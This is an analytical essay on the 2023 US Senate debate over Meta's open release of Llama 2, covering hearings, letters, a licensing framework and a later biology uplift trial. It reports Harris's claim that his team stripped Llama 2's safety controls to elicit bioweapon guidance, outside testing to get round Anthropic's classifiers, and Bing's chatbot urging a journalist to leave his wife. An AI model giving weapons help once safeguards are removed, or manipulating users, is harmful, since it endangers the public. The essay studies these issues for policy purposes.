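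In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3, making it the company's first model to receive those protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than Opus 4, under Level 2. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the stronger protections. It described them as a precaution that it might later remove.

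This gives Amodei's forecast some support. Twenty-two months after the hearing, his company was no longer confident enough about biological and other weapons risks to release its most capable model with only its ordinary safeguards. But Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could supply every missing step, and it was classifying its own product after its own chief executive had made the forecast. The May 2025 decision also came too early to settle whether the forecast was right, because the period Amodei had described ran until July 2026.

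Amodei had forecast what AI systems would be able to do without proper safeguards, and Anthropic had added safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not settle whether his forecast was right. A fair test would have to measure what models can do with their safeguards removed.

The Level 3 protections also illustrate his argument about control. Anthropic used separate AI systems to check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It paid outsiders to find ways round these checks, and planned to retrain its defences when someone succeeded. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the weights, to slow any theft. All of this depends on the developer keeping the weights, because if Anthropic had published Opus 4's weights, users could have run the model without the checks.

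None of the testimony shows that Meta should have kept Llama 2 private. Amodei's forecast was about the most advanced models two or three years later, and Llama 2 trailed the most advanced models of 2023. The forecast would apply to a later Llama model only if that model reached the same dangerous abilities and Meta released it anyway.

### Russell's comparison with enriched uranium

Russell agreed with the other witnesses and raised the issue of legal liability. He imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and a customer buying several pounds and making a bomb. He thought most people would hold the company partly liable, even if it had printed a warning on the packet against keeping too much in one place. He concluded that open-source developers should start considering whether they ought to be liable for releasing things that were "ripe for misuse".

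The warning on the packet is fairly similar to Meta's acceptable use policy, since Meta could not see whether people obeyed it. A prohibition in the licence is a weak defence when a company can foresee serious misuse and cannot prevent it. The comparison also works because enriching uranium and training a large model are both difficult and expensive. In both cases the supplier does a hard part of the work for everyone, including people who could never have done it themselves.

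The uranium analogy works less well for the product. Ordinary shoppers have no use for enriched uranium, but businesses, researchers and hobbyists had many legitimate uses for Llama 2. Nobody at the hearing showed that Llama 2 could help with anything comparable to building a bomb, as enriched uranium certainly could. Uranium is also hard to obtain elsewhere, whereas a person who wanted help writing a fraudulent email in July 2023 could have tried several other chatbots or written it himself. For that person, Llama 2 was closer to a kitchen knife than to uranium, and people do not normally blame the shop when someone uses a knife it sold in a crime.

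The comparison understates the risk of open models in one respect. A supermarket could stop selling uranium and the police could try to recover what it had sold, but people can copy model weights at almost no cost, and each copy works as well as the original.

Bengio used a blunter comparison, which he credited to his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called it apt. The comparison is persuasive for a model that could cause destruction on that scale, but for any other model it assumes the danger that is in dispute. Russell's comparison to uranium is better because uranium is only an ingredient, so one can still ask how much it contributed.

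Liability would also be difficult to apply. Russell said it was not completely clear where it should fall, and that investigators would need to trace harmful output to a particular model and then to whoever had supplied it. He had earlier told the senators that short pieces of machine-written text were very hard to identify. He described a proposal to keep an encrypted record of everything a model produced, so that a website could check suspicious text against it. A company could do this for a model on its own servers, but someone running an altered copy of Llama 2 at home could choose not to keep the record.

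There is still a good reason to make developers liable. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible". If he is right, the best time to influence a release is before it happens, and a developer that expects to pay for foreseeable harm has a reason to be careful. Liability would do little about developers beyond the reach of American courts.

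Russell's other main proposal was to force companies to withdraw systems that behaved unacceptably, for example by copying themselves or breaking into other computers. Amodei also supported a power to recall models. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that consumers often ignored recalls of ordinary products. The problem would be worse with open weights, since a criminal who had downloaded a model because it was dangerous would have reason to keep it.

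### The reply from the other side

No witness at the hearing argued for open release, but what the senators and witnesses said could support much of the case for it. Hawley called a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare". He included Meta among the companies he distrusted and did not suggest open weights as a remedy. Open weights are still one of the few things that would reduce that control, because a company cannot raise the price of a model people already have or take it away.

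Bengio shared the worry about concentrated power, and he knew that his plan to license access to advanced models would concentrate it further. He proposed that a substantial share of the licensed organisations have a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding or goals that served the world as a whole. That might have worked, but it would have depended on the government choosing the right organisations and supervising them well.

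Russell gave defenders of open release another useful example while talking about social media. He and his colleagues had spent three years negotiating with a large platform for access to its data before the platform backed out. He had heard that about nine other people had told an OECD official of similar experiences. A company can withdraw permission when research becomes inconvenient, but researchers who have downloaded Llama 2 do not need Meta's permission to keep studying it.

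In the strongest reply to Amodei, a defender of open release can accept that Meta lost control of Llama 2 but argue that this was also much of the model's value, because Meta can't stop critics from using it any more than it can stop fraudsters. If the risks of current models were "relatively limited", as Amodei said, then the public was getting these benefits at modest risk.

This reply is convincing for Llama 2, at least on the evidence from the hearing, but it is much weaker for a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Independent research on such a model would still be valuable, but one successful attack could outweigh that value, and researchers could study the model without everyone else being able to download it. Weights shared only with researchers can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did, but that is a reason to choose the researchers and guard the weights more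 carefully.

The choice between these two cases depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Research on the marginal risk of open models was thin, and a defender could fairly say that government should not restrict them without better evidence. Russell took the opposite view, writing that in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, the provider has to show that a product is safe before selling it, and if it cannot, "so be it". Under that rule, the lack of evidence would have counted against Meta. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a safety test that would exclude only the systems that threatened human survival.

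## Congressional letters and the proposal to license AI developers

Between July and September 2023, Senator Mark Warner wrote twice to President Biden and once each to thirteen AI companies, and Senator Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Neither senator named Llama 2 in these letters, although some of their requests plainly affected it. House members may also have sent letters about the model. Meanwhile, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would require developers of advanced models to get a licence. The outline was too vague to show whether Meta would have needed one before releasing Llama 2.

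### Warner's letters

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 24 July, six days after the release of Llama 2, he wrote to Biden about the White House commitments. Warner (2023) praised them but noted that they mostly applied to the companies' most advanced products. He wrote that people could also misuse less capable models, and that "a growing roster of highly-capable open source models" would benefit from similar promises before release. He asked the administration, without setting a deadline, to extend all the commitments to less capable models.

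Warner reasoned that weaker models can produce the most frequent misuse, partly because more people use them. He gave no examples, but the argument is plausible, since someone writing scam emails does not need the best model available. Unlike Amodei, who had warned about how severe the harm from biological weapons could be, Warner was worried about how often harm happens. The commitments did little about frequent, smaller harms because their scope was narrow.

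Warner also wanted companies to have a better way to report security threats. Some companies had told him they would not know how best to report a break-in or foreign agents using their tools to improve malware.

On 16 August Warner wrote to the heads of the seven companies that had made the commitments, including Zuckerberg. He complained that companies "such as Meta" did not seem inclined to extend the commitments to their less capable models or to those they had released as open source. This complaint covered Llama 2, but Warner sent almost the same letter to Anthropic, which kept its models on its own servers, so he was not responding to Llama 2's release in particular.

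Warner asked Meta to extend all the July commitments to its less capable models. Meta had already released Llama 2, but it could still have brought in more outside testers and published fuller results. Warner also asked for "licensing terms, and post-deployment monitoring practices" to prevent abuses such as sexual images made without consent and help with biological weapons. Meta's license already banned some of these abuses, but the company could not monitor downloaded copies of Llama 2.

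The letter to Zuckerberg contained no questions and no deadline. Warner did put questions to six companies that had not joined the commitments: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple, Scale AI and Stability AI later joined, though they may have been planning to join anyway. The September commitments were wider in scope and slightly closer to what Warner wanted, but they still did not cover models that a company had already released.

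In his second letter to Biden, on 14 September, Warner asked for a new programme to bring AI experts into the federal government, similar to the US Digital Service, which recruits engineers to improve government technology. He did not mention Meta or open models, and he set no deadline. But the government would have needed such experts to run a licensing system, because officials who cannot assess a model have to rely on what its developer tells them.

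### Markey's letter and Meta's reply

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg on 27 September after the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta planned dozens of chatbots to attract young users. Markey (2023) urged Meta to pause the chatbots' release until it understood how they would affect young people. He asked six questions, on subjects including advertising, data collection and discrimination, and wanted answers by 18 October. The last question was how Meta would comply with its White House commitments.

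Meta answered on 25 October, a week late, in a letter signed by Kevin Martin, its vice president for North America policy. The company did not agree to a pause (Meta, 2023). In September it had introduced an assistant called Meta AI and 28 other chatbots, and it told Markey that the models behind its new text features were "built on the foundation of Llama 2". Markey's questions about teenagers had therefore indirectly concerned Llama 2.

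Meta also wrote that the White House commitments were "geared toward industry frontier models, as distinct from" its new features built with Llama 2. This is good evidence that Meta considered Llama 2 outside the commitments. It also supports Warner's complaint, since Meta was putting chatbots into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram that the commitments did not cover because the underlying model was not powerful enough. Meta did point Markey to the safety information it had already published about Llama 2.

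Some of the safeguards Meta described depended on Meta running the chatbots itself. It filtered out harmful answers before users saw them, collected complaints, and introduced features in stages so that it could fix problems before giving more people access. A company that downloaded Llama 2 for its own chatbot would have had to build such safeguards itself, and could choose not to.

Markey wrote to Zuckerberg again in September 2025, after Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. This time he urged Meta to stop minors from using its chatbots altogether. In *Senator Markey Urges Meta to No Longer Allow Minors to Use AI* (2025), his office noted that Meta had released the chatbots to teenagers despite his earlier request.

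### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year. The framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, is a short outline of what Congress should do:

- **Licensing:** Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licences.
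- **Liability:** The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court when their models caused harm. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI.
- **National security:** The government would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
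- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose essential information about their training data and their models' limits, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models.
- **Consumers and children:** Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell people and offer a human review. Congress would set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

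### What a licence would have required for Llama 2

If Congress had turned this outline into law before July 2023, Meta would first have needed to know whether Llama 2 counted as "sophisticated". The senators gave GPT-4 as an example but set no minimum level of ability or training compute. Llama 2 was a general-purpose model but much less capable than GPT-4. It would have been exempt if regulators had treated GPT-4 as the minimum, and probably covered if they had treated it as a typical case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the government would need to define key terms before it could properly license AI developers.

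Meta might also have needed a licence because of how other people used the model. The framework covered models "used in high-risk situations", and anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could use it in one without telling Meta. The senators did not address whether the developer or the user would then need the licence.

If Meta needed a license under the proposal, its red-teaming would have met part of the testing requirement. An auditor could have asked for much more than Meta published, such as the results of the weapons tests, tests in languages other than English, and evidence about the base models. Incident reporting would have been harder, since Meta relied on other people to report misuse to it.

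It is less clear whether the oversight body could have stopped the release. The licence conditions covered the programmes a company ran, and the senators did not specify a test result that would bar a company from publishing a model's weights. Meta could perhaps have set up all four programmes, obtained its licence and released Llama 2 as it did. A stricter law might have let officials refuse a licence for a dangerous model, but the senators would have had to write that power into the bill.

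Fine-tuning also complicates licensing, because someone who fine-tunes Llama 2 to remove its refusals has, in a sense, developed a new model. Requiring that person to have a licence could extend the law to thousands of hobbyists and small companies, but not requiring one might leave the most dangerous version of a model without a licensed developer. In the liability section, the senators wanted victims to be able to sue "companies and perpetrators", but they did not explain how much responsibility Meta would bear for a model that someone else had altered.

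The export section could have been the strictest part for Meta. The senators called for limits on transferring "advanced" models to China and Russia and did not mention the existing exemption for published software. If Congress had defined "advanced" to include Llama 2 and counted publication as a transfer, Meta could not have legally released the weights openly. The senators did not mention open weights anywhere in the framework, so it is hard to know whether they intended this.

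### The hearing of 12 September

Blumenthal and Hawley discussed the framework at a subcommittee hearing four days after announcing it. The witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, Dally said in his opening statement that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because many foundation models were open source and people could send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. He said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint, so safety rules would need international cooperation to work. He also wanted AI tools to be available to everyone and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Nvidia had an interest in this because it sold the processors developers used to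 build and run AI.

Dally's argument holds for models that were already public, including Llama 2, but not for unreleased ones. Blumenthal used a similar image to argue for quick action, warning that AI would be even harder to contain than social media if "we let this horse get out of the barn".

Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licences and certification. His main safeguard was to keep a person between a model's output and any serious harm. That works for a power company deciding whether to let AI control its grid, but it offers little protection when that person wants to cause harm.

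Smith supported licences for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. He compared them to driving licences and said that a company should not be able to make a model available "until you pass through that gate". He was clearer than the senators, who did not state in their framework that a licence had to come before release. Under his proposal, Meta would have needed government permission before releasing Llama 2 on 18 July, if the model was covered.

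He also supported a "Know Your Cloud" rule, under which AI systems would run in secure data centres. Such a rule, if applied to Llama 2, would have barred people from running it on their own computers, which was much of the point of releasing the weights.

Hawley, whose questions were mostly about children, reminded Smith that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith answered that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. Hawley objected that he did not want companies to learn through failures involving children. Microsoft could fix the chatbot for every user because it ran the chatbot itself, but Meta could not do this for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

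Hartzog thought that audits and certifications were necessary but that companies could reduce them to "box-checking exercises". His criticism applies fairly well to the framework's licence conditions, since a company could run an impressive testing programme and still release a harmful model. He wanted legislators to regulate how companies design AI and to consider whether some systems should exist at all. He suggested borrowing from product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective design. Under that approach, a court might have asked whether Meta acted reasonably in releasing Llama 2 base models with no safety training alongside the safer chat models.

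### Who would benefit from licensing

Supporters of licensing argued that companies should have to meet safety standards before releasing their most powerful models, and that voluntary promises could not guarantee this. Smith made this case for Microsoft, whose *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) quotes his written testimony calling the framework "a strong and positive step". The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* also supports licences for models like GPT-4, along with liability for developers and controls on the "unintended proliferation" of advanced AI. The word "unintended" makes it unclear whether those controls would apply to Llama 2, which Meta released deliberately.

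Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, had already warned about the politics behind such proposals when he commented on Blumenthal and Hawley's June letter about the LLaMA leak. In remarks to VentureBeat that appear in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he argued that officials dislike open source because it is harder to control, and that companies with closed products see it as competition that they would sometimes "rather just see go away". Microsoft's support for licensing fits this suspicion, since it ran its own chatbot and had the lawyers and engineers to obtain a licence, but this does not prove that Smith's safety arguments were insincere.

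The objection is usually that licences cost too much for small developers. This is a weak argument in Meta's case, since Meta could easily have afforded one. The cost would also matter little to other developers if the law covered only models as advanced as GPT-4, because few small companies could afford to train those anyway, but it would matter a great deal if everyone who fine-tuned Llama 2 also needed a licence.

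The objection is stronger when it concerns the licence's conditions. Developers of closed models could more easily meet conditions such as incident reporting, and Meta could not have closed that gap for Llama 2 by spending more. Supporters of licensing can reply that this is a real difference in safety and that the law should take it into account. Like Amodei's argument about control, this reply is stronger for a model that could cause a catastrophe than for Llama 2. The framework included conflict-of-interest rules to stop companies from capturing the regulator, but these would not have removed closed developers' advantage.

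### What became of the proposal

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. But Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would probably take "baby steps". He preferred a simpler bill requiring companies to tell consumers when they were seeing AI-generated content and who owned the AI.

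Kennedy's forecast was closer. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted in a version based on a September 2024 copy of the text. Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal on the subject in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

Under Executive Order 14409, the White House later set up a voluntary review of frontier models before their release. In August 2026 Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain how it was judging the national security risks of new models. The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes the standards as opaque.

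## The closed Senate forum of 13 September 2023

On 13 September 2023, the day after Brad Smith and William Dally testified about licensing, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's open release of AI models at a private meeting in the Senate. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a prominent advocate of regulating social media, said there that his team had got Llama 2 to explain how to make a biological weapon. His claim was far more serious than anything the July witnesses had said about the model. It became public through leaks, which do not include enough detail to show whether he was right.

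### Who met, and why so little is known

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, convened the meeting with Democratic senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republican senators Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. It was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" they held that year. Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not sufficient for the subject, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023).

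More than 65 senators came to hear 22 guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, union leaders and civil rights advocates. About 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, which takes its names from news accounts, also lists Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their companies had opposite interests in open models, since Hugging Face hosts them for download and Anthropic kept its own models closed.

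Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, Jalonick and O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (2023). Schumer moderated the three-hour morning session, and individual senators could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters that her constituents "did not send me here not to ask questions". Josh Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

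According to Fortune (2023), Schumer defended the format by saying that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, later told Fortune that privacy had kept the discussion focused because no senator was trying to get a partisan moment on television. He may well be right that senators learned more this way.

Because the forum was closed, it is a poor source of evidence for everyone else. Miller found that little was known about it beyond official statements, attendees' remarks to the press and leaks. The person who described the meeting to Jalonick and O'Brien would not be named because of the forum's rules. Meta published Zuckerberg's speech "as prepared for delivery", so he may have said something slightly different. At the July hearing, Hawley had made Amodei confirm on the record that Google owned part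 of Anthropic. Nobody could publicly press Harris or Zuckerberg like this at the forum.

Schumer asked the guests whether government should intervene in AI, and they all raised their hands, but they disagreed on specifics. According to the same unnamed attendee, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna opposed the licensing that Microsoft had supported a day earlier. The Washington Post reported that guests also disagreed about open models.

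### Zuckerberg's case for open release

In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) named safety and access as the two "defining issues" for AI. He said Meta had a long history of publishing its work, but its leaders were "not zealots" and kept some things closed. He thought open release was the responsible choice given the state of the technology, and he offered four arguments for it.

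He wanted American companies to set the world's technical standard. He said the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi and that other countries were working on theirs. If Meta had kept its models private, developers who wanted open weights could have built on a foreign model, whose maker would have had less reason to cooperate with Washington. This is a sensible point, and it means an American ban would not have eliminated open models. But it depends on the foreign models being nearly as good. If Meta's were much better, publishing them would also give other countries a capability they lacked. Five days earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed limiting transfers of advanced models to China and Russia, and people in both countries can download weights from a public website.

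Zuckerberg also argued that Meta could make open models safer before releasing them by choosing the training data, testing and fine-tuning the models, and working with cloud companies that added their own filters. He described the filtered versions as the ones "most people will actually use". This is probably true, since a business renting Llama 2 from a cloud company has little reason to avoid the filters, but someone planning an attack can run the model elsewhere without them. Of the measures he listed, the choice of training data is probably the hardest for a user to undo, because the user would have to find what Meta had left out and train the model on it.

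His third argument compared models to ordinary software. He said open-source programs are generally thought to be more secure because more people can look for faults and share the repairs. Meta had said much the same when it released Llama 2. The comparison is only partly apt. A fault in a web browser usually hurts the person using it, who therefore wants it repaired, whereas a chatbot that helps with weapons hurts other people. Programmers can also read a browser's code line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that reveal little on inspection, so outsiders have to find its faults mostly by trying it out.

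Finally, he said that open source "democratizes access" and helps people and businesses compete on more equal terms. It does help, because small companies that could never have trained Llama 2 were free to build products with it. Fortune noted that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests, and Zuckerberg's did too, but the benefit to small companies was real. Whether that benefit justified the risk depended on how much harm people could do with Llama 2, and his published remarks contain no figures on that.

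### The superintelligence condition

Zuckerberg supported open release but said that if AI systems got close to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, "these equities will shift and we'll reconsider this approach". By "equities" he meant the considerations Meta was trying to balance.

This committed Meta to very little. Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence or propose a test for it, and he left Meta to judge when a model was close. Even then, Meta would only have had to reconsider publishing the weights, and could still have published them.

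The condition would also take effect very late. Amodei had warned in July about models that could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. A model could do that and still be worse than most people at plenty of other work, so Zuckerberg's condition would not apply to it. Altman suggested a better approach to reporters on the day of the forum, saying that some things were "totally fine open source" but that companies might not want to release some future models and needed to evaluate models as they went. He set no threshold either, but a rule based on evaluation could at least cover a model that was dangerous in one respect and ordinary in others.

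Meta's later conduct does little to clarify the condition. Its flagship model at the end of 2024, Llama 3.3, was still available to download, which is consistent with what Zuckerberg had said, since the model was nowhere near superintelligence. A decision to keep a model closed would be harder to interpret, because companies also withhold weights for commercial reasons. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord of September 2026, but that does not show whether he thinks the time to reconsider has come.

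### What Harris said about Llama 2

The Washington Post reported the dispute, citing two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, and Maine's Press Herald republished the article. Harris told the room that his team had quickly and cheaply stripped Meta's safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon when prompted. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet.

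The Post did not name the weapon. A later press account, based on one person familiar with the forum and two senators who attended, identified it as anthrax. According to this account, Zuckerberg said that people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris replied that they could not, and that Llama 2's guidance was in any case more detailed. One of the senators recalled that the forum then moved on to the next speaker.

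Meta declined to comment to the Post. Harris said in a statement that by releasing the model Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world" what was safe. The Center for Humane Technology also said, in its introduction to a podcast episode about the forum, that Harris had criticised Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg.

The exchange probably took place. The two press accounts agree on its main points, although they may have shared a source, and neither man is known to have denied it. But the people who heard Harris had not seen the test themselves. They could confirm only what he said, so having more witnesses to his statement does not strengthen the evidence about Llama 2.

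### Whether the claim holds up

The accounts do not make clear which version of Llama 2 Harris's team used. The Post reported that the team had removed the safety controls, which suggests an altered chat model. The later account mentions only "some prompting". Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training, so the Post's account is plausible.

Meta's responsibility depends on what the team did. If the team altered the chat model, the test illustrated a danger that comes with publishing weights. If it found the right prompts, Llama 2 had a weakness that closed models shared, as the experiment with MIT students had shown. If it used the base model, that model had no safety training to remove, and the question was why Meta had released that version at all. The accounts also do not give the model's size, which matters because the 70-billion-parameter version was considerably more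 capable than the smallest one.

It is also unknown whether anyone qualified had checked the answer, as none of the accounts mentions a check. Language models can write confident, well-organised instructions that are wrong, and a team of engineers might miss a mistake that would be obvious to a microbiologist. Harris could not responsibly have published the answer, but he could have shown it privately to government specialists and reported their opinion.

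There was good reason to doubt that the instructions would have worked. Amodei had said in July that AI systems were still unreliable on this subject, and Llama 2 was not among the best of them. It is unlikely to have produced a complete and accurate guide unless the information was already easy to find.

Zuckerberg's reply amounted to saying that the information was easy to find, in which case Llama 2 had added little. But a chatbot can gather scattered material and answer follow-up questions, so even if every fact were public, it might help a wrongdoer who does not know where to look, which sources to trust or how the pieces fit together. Harris's reported answer about the level of detail was an argument of this kind. Neither man is reported to have offered evidence, and Meta had published no figures from its own weapons tests that could have settled the matter.

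They were arguing about Llama 2's marginal risk, which a single impressive answer cannot measure. To measure it, researchers would have had to give the same task to two similar groups of people, one with an altered Llama 2 and the internet and the other with the internet alone, and have specialists score the results without knowing which group had produced them. A third group with a closed chatbot would have shown whether the open weights in particular made a difference.

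### The laboratory trial of 2025

Researchers later ran a study of this kind, though not with Llama 2. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous material, switched off.

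Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure of success, completion of three core tasks, before the trial began.

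Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). That difference of one person could easily have been chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's reported remark, although they were learning general laboratory skills, not looking for a guide to anthrax.

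Other results suggest the models gave some help. The group using them did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members got past 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made errors when participants needed specific genetic sequences or materials.

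The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to succeed. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meta had joined in 2024. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and an independent statistician assigned participants to the groups.

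The result is mildly reassuring about Llama 2. The models in the trial were two years newer and far more capable, so if they did not greatly improve novices' chances, Llama 2 probably would not have either. The result also counts a little against the more alarming versions of Amodei's forecast, since two years had passed and the trial included his own company's models.

But the trial cannot show that Harris was wrong. Its participants were beginners, and someone with some training might have got more out of a model and noticed its mistakes. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and help with planning might matter more for those steps. Making a virus is also different from making anthrax, which is a bacterium. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. The trial also did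 not compare open models with closed ones, so it could not isolate the effect of publishing weights.

### Open models at the later forums

The later forums are somewhat better documented. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* collects statements from the 24 October session, whose guests included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI. According to Miller, the topics included how to balance national security concerns about open models against the opportunity they offered American innovation. Zuckerberg had made much the same case for that opportunity in September.

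Open models came up again on 8 November, at the sixth forum, which covered privacy and liability. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had expected other guests to present open models as a threat to national security. He told Miller he was surprised that the discussion was less divisive than the public debate. Surman accepted that AI posed future security risks but called it a "red herring" to attach those risks to open source.

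He was right that closed models carry risks too, but his phrase does not address Amodei's point about losing control of a released model. At the same forum, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that open and proprietary models both had risks, and that the real question was how to release an open model responsibly. The forum did not produce an answer. The seventh forum, on 29 November, covered open models as part of a discussion of transparency.

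The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with catastrophic risks, including nuclear and biological weapons. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data". Casado, a partner in Andreessen's investment firm, was writing about extinction, not Llama 2, but Harris's claim about anthrax and Zuckerberg's reply also had little or no supporting data. Stuart Russell, who attended the same session, told Miller that the guests who put the risk of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

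Schumer had said in November that legislation was "months, not days, not years" away. When the last two forums ended on 6 December, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the Senate's committees to step in.

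## The Senate Intelligence Committee hearing of 19 September 2023

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly defended open release before the Senate Intelligence Committee six days after Mark Zuckerberg had defended it in a closed meeting. This time senators could question the witness directly. Martin Heinrich asked how any developer could know whether publishing a model was a good idea, and LeCun described the steps Meta had taken with Llama 2. Part of his account contradicts Meta's technical paper, and one of the steps came too late to affect the release.

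Mark Warner chaired the hearing. The other witnesses were Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies AI in China, and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who also taught at the Marine Corps University. The official transcript is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024).

LeCun was an eminent witness who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had urged senators in July to stop companies releasing large models. LeCun was not the best person to explain a release decision, however. He told the committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) that his work at Meta did not involve "developing products or policies". He offered several times to put senators in touch with colleagues who knew more. Meta answered the committee's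 follow-up questions in writing on 12 January 2024, almost four months after the hearing.

### Warner's warning about foreign governments

Warner said in his opening statement that publishing a capable model's weights and code was "a boost to foreign governments" as well as to start-ups, university researchers and hobbyists. He expected those governments to use models released by American companies for military and intelligence work. He also wanted to know whether such models would help countries with modest hacking abilities catch up with stronger ones.

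At the July hearing, senators and witnesses had talked mostly about individuals who might use a model to build a weapon or run a scam. A government already has engineers and computers, so open weights mainly save it time and money. Warner said the head of the White House science office had recently suggested that people could now get a version of a large language model for "pennies on the dollar", perhaps because of releases like LLaMA.

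Meta used about 3.3 million hours of processor time to train the Llama 2 base models. Touvron and colleagues counted it as an environmental benefit that other companies would not have to repeat the training, but foreign defence ministries would not have to repeat it either. This would matter most to countries that could not train a large model of their own. Ding told the committee that Chinese laboratories had already built models similar to ChatGPT, though not as good, so it would matter less to China.

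Marco Rubio of Florida, the committee's senior Republican, added that a model can influence a government's decisions without being the best available. He feared that an authoritarian leader might start a war on a flawed system's advice that the moment was right. This is a reasonable objection to the view that Llama 2 was harmless because it trailed GPT-4. But a model built in the leader's own country could mislead him just as easily, so Rubio's example is a weak argument against publishing weights.

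### LeCun's case for open platforms

LeCun named safety and access as the two "defining issues" for AI, the same phrase Zuckerberg had used at the forum. He wanted a basic open model to serve as a common foundation, much as open-source software does for the internet. Companies would build their own products on top of it, some of them closed, as he did not think every model should be open.

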